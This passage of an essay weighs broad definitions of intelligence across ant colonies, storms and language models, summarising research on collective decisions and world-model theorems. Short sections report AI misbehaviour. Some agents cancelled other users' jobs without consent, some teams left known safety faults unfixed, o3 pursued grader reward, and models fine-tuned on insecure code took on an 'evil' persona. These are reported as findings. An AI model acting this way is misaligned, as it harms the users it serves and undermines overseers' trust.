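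GPT-5's estimated score, L = 13.8, relies on entropy, which here measures how unpredictable each character of a text is. Chattopadhyay found 0.77 bits per character in books from Project Gutenberg and 0.74 in GPT-5's prose. Over a 100-character sentence, the difference is 3 bits, so GPT-5 supposedly hits the target one eighth (2⁻³) as often as the human writer.

No one judged the quality of any sentence to obtain these scores. The human score follows from the assumption that experts always succeed, and the model's score follows from the human score and a small difference in predictability. Unpredictability is a poor stand-in for quality. Random typing on the 27 symbols used here has an entropy of about 4.75 bits per character, and the same formula would give it an impossible probability of about 10¹²⁰ of hitting the target. Chattopadhyay acknowledges that entropy is only a proxy and that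 a poor baseline can inflate or suppress the result.

L also has a problem at the other end of the scale. Maxwell's demon is an imaginary being that sorts the molecules of a gas by speed. With one choice of cutoff speed, a demon that sorts 100 molecules has L = 9.4, which is lower than GPT-5's. The same demon in a cubic millimetre of air has an L of about 2 × 10¹⁵, because it applies the same rule to vastly more molecules. If L measured intelligence, moving the demon to a bigger box would make it far more intelligent than any writer.

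### A law for search

Temperature earns its usefulness from laws, and there is at least one candidate for a law about search. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, consider tasks in which a checker can recognise a correct solution, such as writing a program that passes certain tests. A system can always solve such a task eventually by trying every candidate, so what it gains from learning is speed. They prove that the greatest possible speed-up satisfies

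log(speed-up) = I(h : D)

where h is the solution, D is the training data, and I(h : D) is the amount of information they share. If the data share 20 bits with the solution, training can make an ideal solver about a million times faster, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. On the scale of K this is 6, with an untrained general-purpose solver as the null model.

This statement connects efficiency at search to something other than efficiency, which the amoeba and flatworm calculations don't do. It also suggests comparing a language model with how much search the task would take without the training, which is a less arbitrary baseline than random tokens. And it gives a reason not to judge models by accuracy alone. Achille and Soatto show that a system with unlimited computing power could solve every such task by brute force without learning anything, so they propose measuring success per unit of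 time or computation.

The law has limits as a measure. It describes an ideal solver, and its definition of shared information relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate exactly how much information a real model shares with its training data. The law also requires learning. One could try to extend it to an amoeba by treating evolution as a kind of training, but a storm has nothing comparable.

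## Ant colonies, and whether what explains them carries over to teams of language models

A broad definition of intelligence might provide a shared explanation as well as a measure. If the mechanism that lets an ant colony solve problems also operates in groups of language models, then we learn something about the models by calling both groups intelligent. Biologists use the term "collective intelligence" when they attribute problem-solving to a group rather than to any one member. Ant colonies are the standard example. Developers now often run language models in teams, so researchers can check whether the explanation carries over.

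### Choosing a path

Argentine ants can find the shorter of two routes to food even though no single ant compares the routes. Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, tested this with a bridge between nest and food that split into two branches. Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz (2000), in *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour*, report results for a bridge whose long branch was twice the length of the short one. In 14 experiments both branches were open from the start, and the colony usually settled on the short one. In 18 others the experimenters added the short branch 30 minutes after the long one, and the colony kept using the long branch.

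One mechanism explains why ants usually settle on the shorter of two branches to food, and why they stay on the long branch when the short one opens late. Ants lay a pheromone, a chemical that attracts other ants, as they walk. The first to return with food are those that happened to take the short branch in both directions, so nestmates choosing a branch find more pheromone on the short one. They follow it and add to it, which attracts still more ants. When the short branch opens late, the long one already has a strong trail, and the same feedback keeps the ants on it. Even when both branches are open from the start, a colony can get stuck on the long one if the first ants happen to mark it.

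Evaporation could free the colony from an old trail. Computer scientists who borrowed the ants' method for route-planning programs write the change in each round as

τ_new = (1 − e)τ_old + Δτ

where τ is the amount of pheromone on a stretch of path, e is the share that evaporates and Δτ is what the ants add. With e = 0.5, a typical setting in these programs, an abandoned trail of 100 units falls to about 3 in five rounds. With e = 0.01 it would still be at 95. The Argentine ant's pheromone lasts too long for the colony to switch, so programmers make their artificial pheromone evaporate faster than is biologically plausible.

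Someone who knew only that the colony "wants the shortest path" would have predicted the first set of results and been wrong about the second.

### Choosing a nest

Colonies do better than single ants at a different kind of choice, one that includes a decoy. A person who can't decide between a cheap flat and one close to work may pick the second after seeing a third flat that is just as close but in worse condition. The third flat is the decoy. It shouldn't affect the choice between the other two, but it makes the flat it resembles look better.

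Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment by the biologist Stephen Pratt and a colleague. They offered 26 ant colonies a choice between two nests, A and B, and the colonies split about equally. It made no difference when they added decoys, such as a nest that resembled B but was even brighter inside (these ants dislike bright nests). In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) compared colonies with ants that had to choose alone, and found that decoys misled the single ants but not the colonies.

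The likely reason is that an ant in a colony doesn't need to compare nests. Scouts look for sites and lead nestmates to any they accept. When enough ants have gathered at a site (a quorum), they start carrying the rest of the colony there. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a simple model in which each ant accepts a nest if it is good enough and otherwise keeps searching. The model reproduces colonies' choices. An ant that judges nest B by a fixed standard isn't affected by a decoy, and in a large colony it may never have visited the decoy.

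If no ant compares the nests, something else must make the colony favour the better one. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, propose that the ants have different standards. Suppose ten ants judge two nests of quality 6 and 7. If every ant accepts anything above 5, all ten accept both nests and the colony can't tell them apart. If the ants' minimum standards run from 1 to 10, six ants accept the worse nest and seven accept the better one, and recruitment can amplify that small lead until the colony chooses the better nest. Yamamoto and Hasegawa found that colonies of *Myrmica kotokui* preferred the better of two options and that their workers had different standards.

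*Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* cites an experiment in which ant colonies beat single ants at a difficult perceptual task but lost to them at an easy one. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, argue that a colony's apparent rationality depends on how strongly its members reinforce one another's choices. The best strength for this feedback depends on the number of options, so a colony whose feedback suits two options may change its preference when an experimenter adds a third.

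### Moving a load

It is usually hard to compare a group with its members because they face different problems. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) used a problem that works at any size in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*. Ants and people both had to get a T-shaped load through two narrow doorways. The load gets through only after a particular series of turns, and the most obvious first move is wrong.

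Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* quotes the results. Very few single ants solved the puzzle. Groups of about seven solved it about half the time, and groups of about 80 always solved it given enough time. People working alone solved it in fewer than 13 attempts about 60% of the time. Groups of people who could talk did so about 75% of the time, and groups who wore masks and glasses and could neither speak nor gesture did so about 17% of the time. People did better than ants on average, but according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, the slowest human groups did worse than the best ant groups.

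The ants' improvement comes from how they pull. In the model that Dreyer and colleagues used, an ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds. It then tends to pull in the direction the load is already moving, and this tendency is stronger in larger groups. Small groups make the load wander at random. In a large group, no single ant can change the load's direction much, so when the load hits a wall, it slides along until it reaches an opening. The load's movement thus works as a short-term memory of the group's direction, although no ant remembers it.

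The silent people also went along with the direction the load was moving, and this made them perform worse. They tended to choose the move they expected others to choose, which was the obvious one. A person working alone could think about that move and reject it, so by conforming, the group lost an ability that its members had and that individual ants lack.

### Does "intelligence" explain any of this?

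A sceptic can accept all these results and say that the mechanism alone explains the colony's behaviour. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* states much of this argument in its title. If we know how ants accept nests, recruit each other and follow trails, we can simulate what the colony will do, and calling the colony intelligent doesn't improve the simulation.

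Defenders reply that a description of the group can predict its errors and recoveries. Ron, Pinkoviezky and colleagues (2018), in *Bi-stability in cooperative transport by ants in the presence of obstacles*, modelled a group carrying a load towards a wall with an opening big enough for an ant but too small for the load. Their model treats the ants and the load as one system and predicts that the load can swing back and forth along the wall or settle near the opening. In CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, the physicist Ofer Feinerman, who worked on both load studies, says that moving as a group helps ants get a load over rocks, but would leave them stuck in dead ends if individual ants that know the way didn't pull the group out.

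The reply shows that some useful quantities, such as the strength of a trail or the persistence of a group of carriers, belong to groups and not to any single ant. But we can make these predictions without the word "intelligent". The sceptic is right that the word doesn't explain what a colony does, but we still need to describe more than single ants.

The word "intelligence" could still be useful for grouping systems. If it means reaching a fixed goal by variable means, large groups of carriers fit the definition fairly well, while the colony that stayed on the long branch fits it badly. For the grouping to be fruitful in Carnap's sense, a general statement should also hold for both colonies and other groups. The best candidate is a statement about when errors cancel out.

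### The condition for errors to cancel

Suppose that N ants each estimate the quality of a nest. Each estimate has variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average contains N terms of size σ² and N(N − 1) terms of size ρσ², all divided by N². This simplifies to

variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

If the estimates are independent (ρ = 0), a hundred ants reduce the variance to 1% of a single ant's. If ρ is 0.1, they reduce it to about 11%, and even a million ants couldn't get it below 10%. *Collective route memories emerge through differential forgetting of navigational information*, a study of homing pigeons, notes that biologists typically explain collective intelligence by the pooling of independent information.

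Fokoué, Babbitt and Levental (2026), in *Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence*, go much further and claim that ant colonies and random forests are isomorphic, meaning they match part for part. A random forest is a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a flowchart of questions about the data. If all the trees learned from the same data in the same way, they would make the same mistakes, so the program trains each tree on a random sample of the data and chooses each question from a random selection of features, such as age or income. Fokoué and colleagues match ants with trees, the ants' random exploration with the random selection of features, and the quorum with the forest's vote.

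Fokoué and colleagues prove that the variance formula applies to both systems. But the proof needs only an average of estimates that all have the same variance and the same correlation with one another, so it applies equally to a panel of wine judges. They apply it to ants by treating the colony's decision as a plain average of the ants' assessments, though they acknowledge that recruitment and quorums don't really work that way. They also assume, as an approximation, that correlation falls in a straight line as ants explore more, and their tests use simulated ants.

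Their theorem about exploration contains a slip as well. It says that

ρ ≤ ρ_max(1 − θ)

where θ is the share of features that a tree may consider, or the probability that an ant explores. If trees may consider every feature, θ is 1 and the correlation should be zero or less. But Fokoué and colleagues define ρ_max as the correlation in exactly that case, and their own experiment shows that correlation rises with the share of features. Their graphs use one minus the share instead, which makes sense. An ant that explores more corresponds to a tree that sees fewer features.

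The most important difference between the two systems is feedback. Ants respond to each other's trails and recruitment, while the trees in a standard random forest don't use each other's predictions. A forest therefore can't get stuck as the colony did on the long branch. The load puzzle doesn't fit the correspondence either, because the larger groups improved by pulling together more consistently, not by averaging independent guesses about the route.

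A general condition remains. If a group works by pooling its members' judgements, the members' errors must be at least partly independent. This is a weaker claim than an isomorphism, but researchers can test it on language models.

### Thirty copies of one model

A language model picks its words partly at random, so several copies can give different answers to the same question. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested whether the copies can be treated as a crowd, using 529 questions that ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models and measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer that is a thousand times too large has an error of 3.

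They split each error into three parts:

error = overall bias + shared error on this question + scatter of this answer

Averaging the answers of several copies of a language model reduces their scatter but not the error they share, just as averaging thirty weighings on a bathroom scale that reads five kilograms too heavy still gives a weight about five kilograms too high. For a given question, one copy's scatter was almost uncorrelated with another's, so in this sense the copies were independent. But the shared error accounted for about 91% of the variance in errors across questions.

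The number of independent answers that a team is worth is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.906, a team of thirty copies is equivalent to 30/27.3, or about 1.1, independent answers. In practice, teams of thirty had errors only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's. Independent answers that were also unbiased on each question would have reduced the error by at least 74%. Three rounds of debate between the copies removed 93% of the disagreement within teams but did not change the shared error.

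Using different models helps a little. Errors by two different models had a correlation of 0.59, which makes thirty answers equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Mixed teams of similarly accurate models had errors 6.6% smaller than teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. These models were fairly small, with up to 72 billion parameters, but larger ones may have the same problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite earlier studies in which the errors of different models were more correlated when the models were more capable.

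Other tests had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)*, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Model Capability Dominates (2026)* reports that telling copies of a model to use different strategies on competition mathematics did not solve the problem. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models (2026)*, however, groups of models chosen for their diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, usually by about one in a hundred or less where the paper breaks the figures down.

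Copies of one model therefore mostly fail to meet the condition that explains good nest choices. The ants in a colony are close relatives, but they visit different places and have different standards. Copies of a model have the same training, and if they also receive the same prompt, they differ only through random word choice.

### What ant research would have predicted

The lack of variety matters even when every copy is right. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had language models send jobs to two simulated servers. At the last decision, nine agents each had one unfinished job. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

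min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

Nine agents each had to send a request to A or B. They received identical prompts, couldn't communicate, and learned that A had just processed a job successfully. Sending seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight jobs, while sending all nine to A would complete only six. Four of the five models sent nearly every valid request to A and left B idle. Each agent followed good evidence, but the group wasted a quarter of the available capacity.

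Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to the prompt without saying what it was for. They gave all nine agents in a group either the same number or different ones, and used the same numbers overall in both conditions. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Nine different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
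| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol and Gemini chose A about equally often in both conditions with numbers, so the improvement came from differences within each group. In a related test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but did so in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. This resembles Yamamoto and Hasegawa's ants, whose different thresholds let a colony respond in a graded way although each ant can only respond or not. A biologist who knew that work could have predicted that nine identical agents would crowd together and that differences between them would help, but would have found it harder to predict which models would use a meaningless number.

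Ants also coordinate through traces they leave in their surroundings, such as pheromone trails. Biologists call this stigmergy. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides some evidence that it works for language models. In one simulation, patients' agents had to book urgent appointments at a full clinic, and could read and write shared notes and a shared calendar. For every model but one, agents that couldn't message each other did at least as well as agents that could. With Claude Opus 5, the silent teams booked the urgent patient in time and found a new slot for the displaced one in 81% of cases, compared with 70% for teams that exchanged messages. In another simulation, where agents shared a computing budget but had no such notes, silent teams did much worse than teams that could talk. The simulations differ in other ways too, so the notes may not be the whole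 explanation.

### What depends on language and roles

Ezaki and colleagues' experiment also contains something like the short branch that opened late. Server A broke down and recovered, but the agents' status report still listed it as unavailable. At the first decision after the recovery, Luna and Haiku never tried A in 1,152 decisions, either under the ordinary instructions or with a reminder of the rules. Ezaki and colleagues then added 69 words explaining that A could recover and would stay available if it did. With this explanation and a more detailed layout of the status report, Haiku tried A 99% of the time and Luna 58%. With the explanation and the short report, both tried it less than 2% of the time. The ants and the agents both missed an option that had improved, but an experimenter can't tell a colony that a new branch may appear. The agents' behaviour depended on the meaning of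 a few sentences and on how the report presented the facts.

Language also lets people assign roles, and roles create a problem that ant research wouldn't have fully predicted. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model. In one task, they were told to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs to at most $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how to weigh lives against money.

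Teams usually caught fewer cases than single agents. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. How a model behaves on its own, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

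Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Each programmer had one part of the program to write. Teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did, noticed fewer harmful results, and were less likely to fix those they noticed. Across the models, single agents caught a larger share of cases than teams, by 24 percentage points. Adjusting for whether anyone tested the program and noticed harm reduces the difference to 17 points, and also adjusting for whether anyone tried to fix it reduces the difference to 4.

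Ant research could have predicted part of this. In Bonabeau and colleagues' model of how ants divide labour, the stimulus from a neglected task grows until even reluctant workers respond. An untested program produces no such stimulus, so nobody may notice that the test is missing. But by these figures, that accounts for less than a third of the difference. More of the difference appears only at the third step, when agents had seen a problem and left it alone. Some said the problem was someone else's responsibility, which requires assigned responsibilities and an understanding of where one's own ends.

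The analysis shows an association but doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the missed cases. The language model that classified the behaviours from transcripts knew how each run had turned out, although it had to quote evidence for each judgement. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the difference for only one model. However, the most reliable remedy was based on this explanation and worked fairly well. It made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code, and had the manager write down the safety requirements. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help.

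Paliskara and colleagues found a similar failure when agents worked for different people. In the simulation with the shared computing budget, each agent had a queue of jobs from one researcher, and the budget was too small to run every job. Teams of Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% when one agent served all the researchers. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

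The ants carrying a load showed the opposite pattern, with groups of 80 succeeding far more often than groups of seven. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the ants all pulled for the same nest while the agents' users had competing interests. The members also work differently. *Conversable Complexity*, a paper on groups of language models by Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), points out that the units in traditional simulations have to follow their rules at every step, whereas a language-model agent can decline to act. The model of ants carrying a load has no rule for leaving the work to others. In teams of GPT and Qwen models, agents also stopped or shrank another user's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

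The agents did better when someone set their priorities. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped Claude teams of every size. In another simulation, four agents competed to get software changes approved before a deadline, and teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value. With a leader, a list of priorities and an instruction to drop the least important change, they reached 97%, more than a single agent serving all four users. Opus 5 agents did about as well without the leader, as long as they had the list.

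## What a broad definition predicts about a single language model

When people ask whether ChatGPT is intelligent, they usually have a single system in mind, but they could mean the trained weights (the network's adjustable numbers after training), one conversation, the character that talks to the user, or the model together with its memory and tools. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) mentions a list of six such framings, which also includes the collective and the lineage.

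Even a simple prediction, such as whether a language model learns from experience, depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Abel and colleagues count this boundary as part of the observer's reference frame. The weights stay the same during use, so a system made up only of the weights doesn't learn. If the system includes the conversation, it does learn in a sense, because the model's later answers depend on what the user said earlier. If it also includes a file where the model keeps notes, the model can still use the information next week. We therefore have to fix the boundary before we can say what a definition predicts.

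### What are we judging?

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) compare ChatGPT with a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The bacterium meets their three conditions for agency. It makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings (individuality). Because it can die, some chemicals are good for it and others bad (normativity). And it acts on its surroundings according to these norms instead of only being acted on (interactional asymmetry).

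They conclude that ChatGPT is not an agent. People build and maintain it, its training reduces an error measure that developers chose, and it does nothing until a prompt arrives. But they find it hard to say what "the system" is. It could be the text that the network is processing, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which would run any other program just as well.

Where the system's boundary is drawn affects Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict on interactional asymmetry. They compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and needs notes and photographs to pursue his plans. In a loop with memory and tools, a model's own output helps determine what it does next, so they grant that it partly becomes the source of its actions. But memory and tools don't make the model maintain itself or give it norms of its own, so the larger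 system still fails the other two conditions.

David Chalmers asks a different question in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He says that when we use a chatbot, we talk to something with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whether or not it really believes anything. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, replies that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has real beliefs and desires. We can predict a model's behaviour without settling that. If a model quasi-believes that a file is in a certain folder, we can expect it to look there.

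Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* how Chalmers identifies the thing that has these states. It should do the actual processing, last through the conversation, have fairly coherent apparent beliefs and desires, have the quasi-beliefs it appears to have, and be a single unified system. The abstract model meets these criteria poorly because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. A particular computer does no better, because servers in New York, Texas and California may handle successive steps of one conversation, and each may handle many other conversations at the same time.

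Chalmers chooses the "thread", a sequence of running models in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares the thread to the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Many machines run the cart, but it is still a real, lasting thing that customers can put items in.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because little more than the transcript connects one step of the conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because a model stores lists of numbers as it processes each token and can use them when it processes later tokens. When Llama 3 70B predicts what follows the 101st token, it uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

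This is much more than a transcript, but the same weights could recompute all of it from the transcript. The links therefore save the model from repeating computation, but they add no facts about the conversation beyond what the transcript and weights already determine. A different model would compute different numbers from the same text, so Beckmann and Butlin count changing the model mid-conversation as a change of individual, while Chalmers's thread continues through the change.

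We can also ask whether the character a chatbot plays has a mind. Two people playing *Dungeons & Dragons* might speak as a ruthless queen and a rambling bard, and an onlooker could predict the game by attributing beliefs and desires to both characters. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, deny that the queen and the bard have minds, because the players' minds explain the game more simply. They think a chatbot's character is different, since attributing its apparent mental states to it is the most efficient way to predict the conversation. Whether this is true depends on the model. If we can predict a model's behaviour better from the goal "do what the grader rewards" than from its helpful manner, as was the case for the late version of o3 in some tests, then the chatbot looks more like a player speaking as a character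 than like the character itself.

Still, tracking the character can help us make predictions we would otherwise miss. Beckmann and Butlin describe experiments in which further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gave models a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated contexts. Someone who thought only about coding skills wouldn't expect this.

The table shows how the verdicts change with the boundary. The entries for the two definitions of intelligence are inferences from their wording.

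| What we judge | Legg and Hutter: goals across environments | Pezzulo and Levin: fixed goal, variable means | Barandiaran and Almendros: agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Has a score, since weights plus a way of picking tokens form a rule for choosing actions | No particular goal until a prompt supplies one | No: a fixed set of operations |
| One conversation | Shows performance in only one environment | Yes, if the model tries other means when one fails | No: it reacts to prompts |
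| Character | May score differently from another character with the same weights | Yes, if its goals stay the same when its means change | No: the user helps to create the impression of a partner |
| Model with memory and tools | Has more actions available, so its score may differ | Yes, with more means available | No, but partly the source of its actions |

### What follows from membership

Suppose we take the system to be the model with memory and tools, and agree that it is intelligent by Pezzulo and Levin's definition. We can infer from this alone only what is true of everything that meets the definition, including the newt's kidney cells, so it doesn't show whether the system can write a contract or find a bug.

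To predict more, we need the specific content of a definition and usually further premises. Agüera y Arcas's definition includes prediction, and Legg and Hutter's includes reaching goals in many environments. Researchers have connected both ideas to other properties of AI systems. We can ask whether each connection would also hold for a storm or an ant colony. We would learn nothing distinctive about a language model from a prediction that also held for storms. A prediction that held for colonies and language models, but not for storms, would be the best evidence that a broad definition identifies something the two share.

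### Prediction, compression and test scores

Predicting text and compressing it are nearly the same task. A program that gives the next symbol a probability p can store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits. A symbol with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a less likely one takes more. Researchers divide the total by the length of the text to get bits per character, which is lower for better predictors.

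Language models can be expected to compress text well, since the first stage of their training rewards it. Delétang and colleagues reported a more surprising result in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed pieces of pictures to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the PNG format, and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the FLAC format. These figures exclude the model itself, which is needed to decompress the files and takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes for each of its 70 billion parameters.

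*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared language models' text compression with their average scores on tests of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning. The relationship was almost linear, so the number of bits a model used per character was a good predictor of its average score. "Intelligence" in the title means this average score.

The later paper *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) found a logarithmic relationship between compression and coding ability, not a linear one. It tested open models on coding tasks in several programming languages and measured compression on code from GitHub that the models hadn't seen. If the relationship were linear, going from 0.8 to 0.7 bits per character would improve the score as much as going from 0.4 to 0.3. If it is logarithmic, the second step improves the score about twice as much,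 because it is a larger proportional reduction. Over a narrow range the two curves look alike, so a line that fits one group of models may poorly predict the scores of much better ones.

An average over all characters can also hide an important skill. Suppose a book of a million characters contains the sum 3,482 × 716 = 2,493,112. A model that can't multiply and guesses each of the answer's seven digits needs about 23 bits to encode them, while a model that multiplies perfectly needs almost none. The difference changes the book's average by only 0.00002 bits per character, although it could decide the result of an arithmetic test.

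The relationship also concerns only the model's weights after the first stage of training. Later training aims at more than predicting ordinary text, and access to a search engine can raise a model's score on factual questions without changing its weights. So bits per character is a weaker guide to the assistant that people use.

A storm has no bits per character, because it doesn't assign probabilities to text. We could treat the share of ants on each path as a colony's prediction of where food will be, and measure how well it matches the food. But without a test, we would have no reason to expect colonies with better predictions to be better at choosing nests or carrying loads. The studies have established this kind of pattern among language models. A defender of the predictive definition would need to find a similar pattern in other systems to show that it comes from prediction in general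 and not from how developers build these networks.

### Competence requires a model of the environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a link between goals and internal models. If an agent can reach enough different goals in an environment, its choices reveal how that environment works.

A world model here is a set of probabilities. Each gives the probability P that the next state will be s′ if the environment is in state s and the agent takes action a. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of steps such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". A goal may also offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

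The proof has these premises:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent has at least two actions.
- The agent can see the whole state, and can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

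The error in the model that one can recover from the agent's choices is then at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P̂ is the recovered estimate.

Suppose a robot faces a sticky button that works 70% of the time, and we offer it a bet on ten presses. Starting with action A is a bet that the button will work at most r times, and starting with B is a bet that it will work more than r times. For r = 6, the best choice is B, which wins about 65% of the time. For r = 7, it is A, which wins about 62% of the time. If a perfect agent chooses B for r = 6 and A for r = 7, the button must work between about 65% and 74% of the time. We can infer this range from the robot's first moves alone, and betting on more presses narrows it.

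An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but it can't be far off if it must succeed often enough at long sequences. For an event with P = 0.5, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Depth of goals | At least 90% of the best possible success rate | At least 10% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Even an agent that does quite badly must therefore encode a fairly accurate model if it meets the standard for very long goals. Rare events are an exception. If P = 0.01, even the better agent's error at depth 101 can be about 0.015, which is larger than the probability.

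Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if it only has to reach the right state at the next step. It needs to know which button is more reliable, but not whether that button works 60% or 90% of the time. So the result separates systems that plan over several steps from those that only choose the best immediate response, even though many broad definitions cover both.

An older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, supposedly showed that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller follows a fixed rule. That rule could be to do the same thing in every state, so a thermostat stuck at 20° would count as a model of the room. Under the new theorem, a system has a model only if the probabilities recovered from it match the environment, so a system can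 lack one.

The proof shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan or has anything like a map inside it, so the paper proves less than its title may suggest.

### Do language models meet the premises?

A language model usually picks its words partly at random and sees only part of its surroundings, so it breaks two of the premises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents. Agents that choose at random still encode a model, although the model one can recover is less accurate. They also have to meet a stricter standard, with δ below one half. Cifuentes also shows that a smaller set of goals is enough, with only two alternatives in each goal.

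The premise that an agent can get from any state to any other is a bigger problem. A conversation only gets longer, so if we take the whole text so far as the state, the model never visits the same state twice and nobody can repeat the test with the button. A game that restarts or a simulated machine fits the theorem much better. A model working on real files fits it only if someone can undo its changes, and a model that browses the web encounters pages that other people keep editing.

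Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an agent can't maintain the required level of competence for goals of every depth unless it is optimal. Their proof covers agents whose choices depend only on the present state and the goal. If such an agent isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is some long enough goal on which it will fail more often than that. The original theorem still holds for goals up to a fixed depth, but we can't make the recovered model as accurate as we like by assuming the same competence at longer and longer goals.

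Real agents often do well at some tasks and fail completely at others. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate. The probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

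Lu and colleagues show that an agent that does well on goals that test only a particular transition, such as unlocking a door with a key, must encode a good estimate of that transition's probability, even if it gets other transitions wrong. In a maze with 625 positions, they put a key and a door where the agent had passed this test, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent usually reached the key and the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops on its way to the pen and paper. A practical drawback of the test is that the examiner must already have a good estimate of the true probability.

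They also prove that we can't tell from poor behaviour alone whether an agent is competent but misinformed, or well informed but bad at planning. When an agent does badly at a set of goals, we can always construct a false picture of the environment in which the same behaviour would be good enough.

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent that reliably follows a range of verbal instructions must have a partial model of the world, covering the actions those instructions involve. A robot arm that picks up blocks on request has to encode what happens when its gripper closes next to a block, but not what happens everywhere else in the room. In experiments with simulated blocks, they used language models to select the actions worth considering and predict their results. This worked better than asking the language model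 to predict the results of every action, which was slow and inaccurate.

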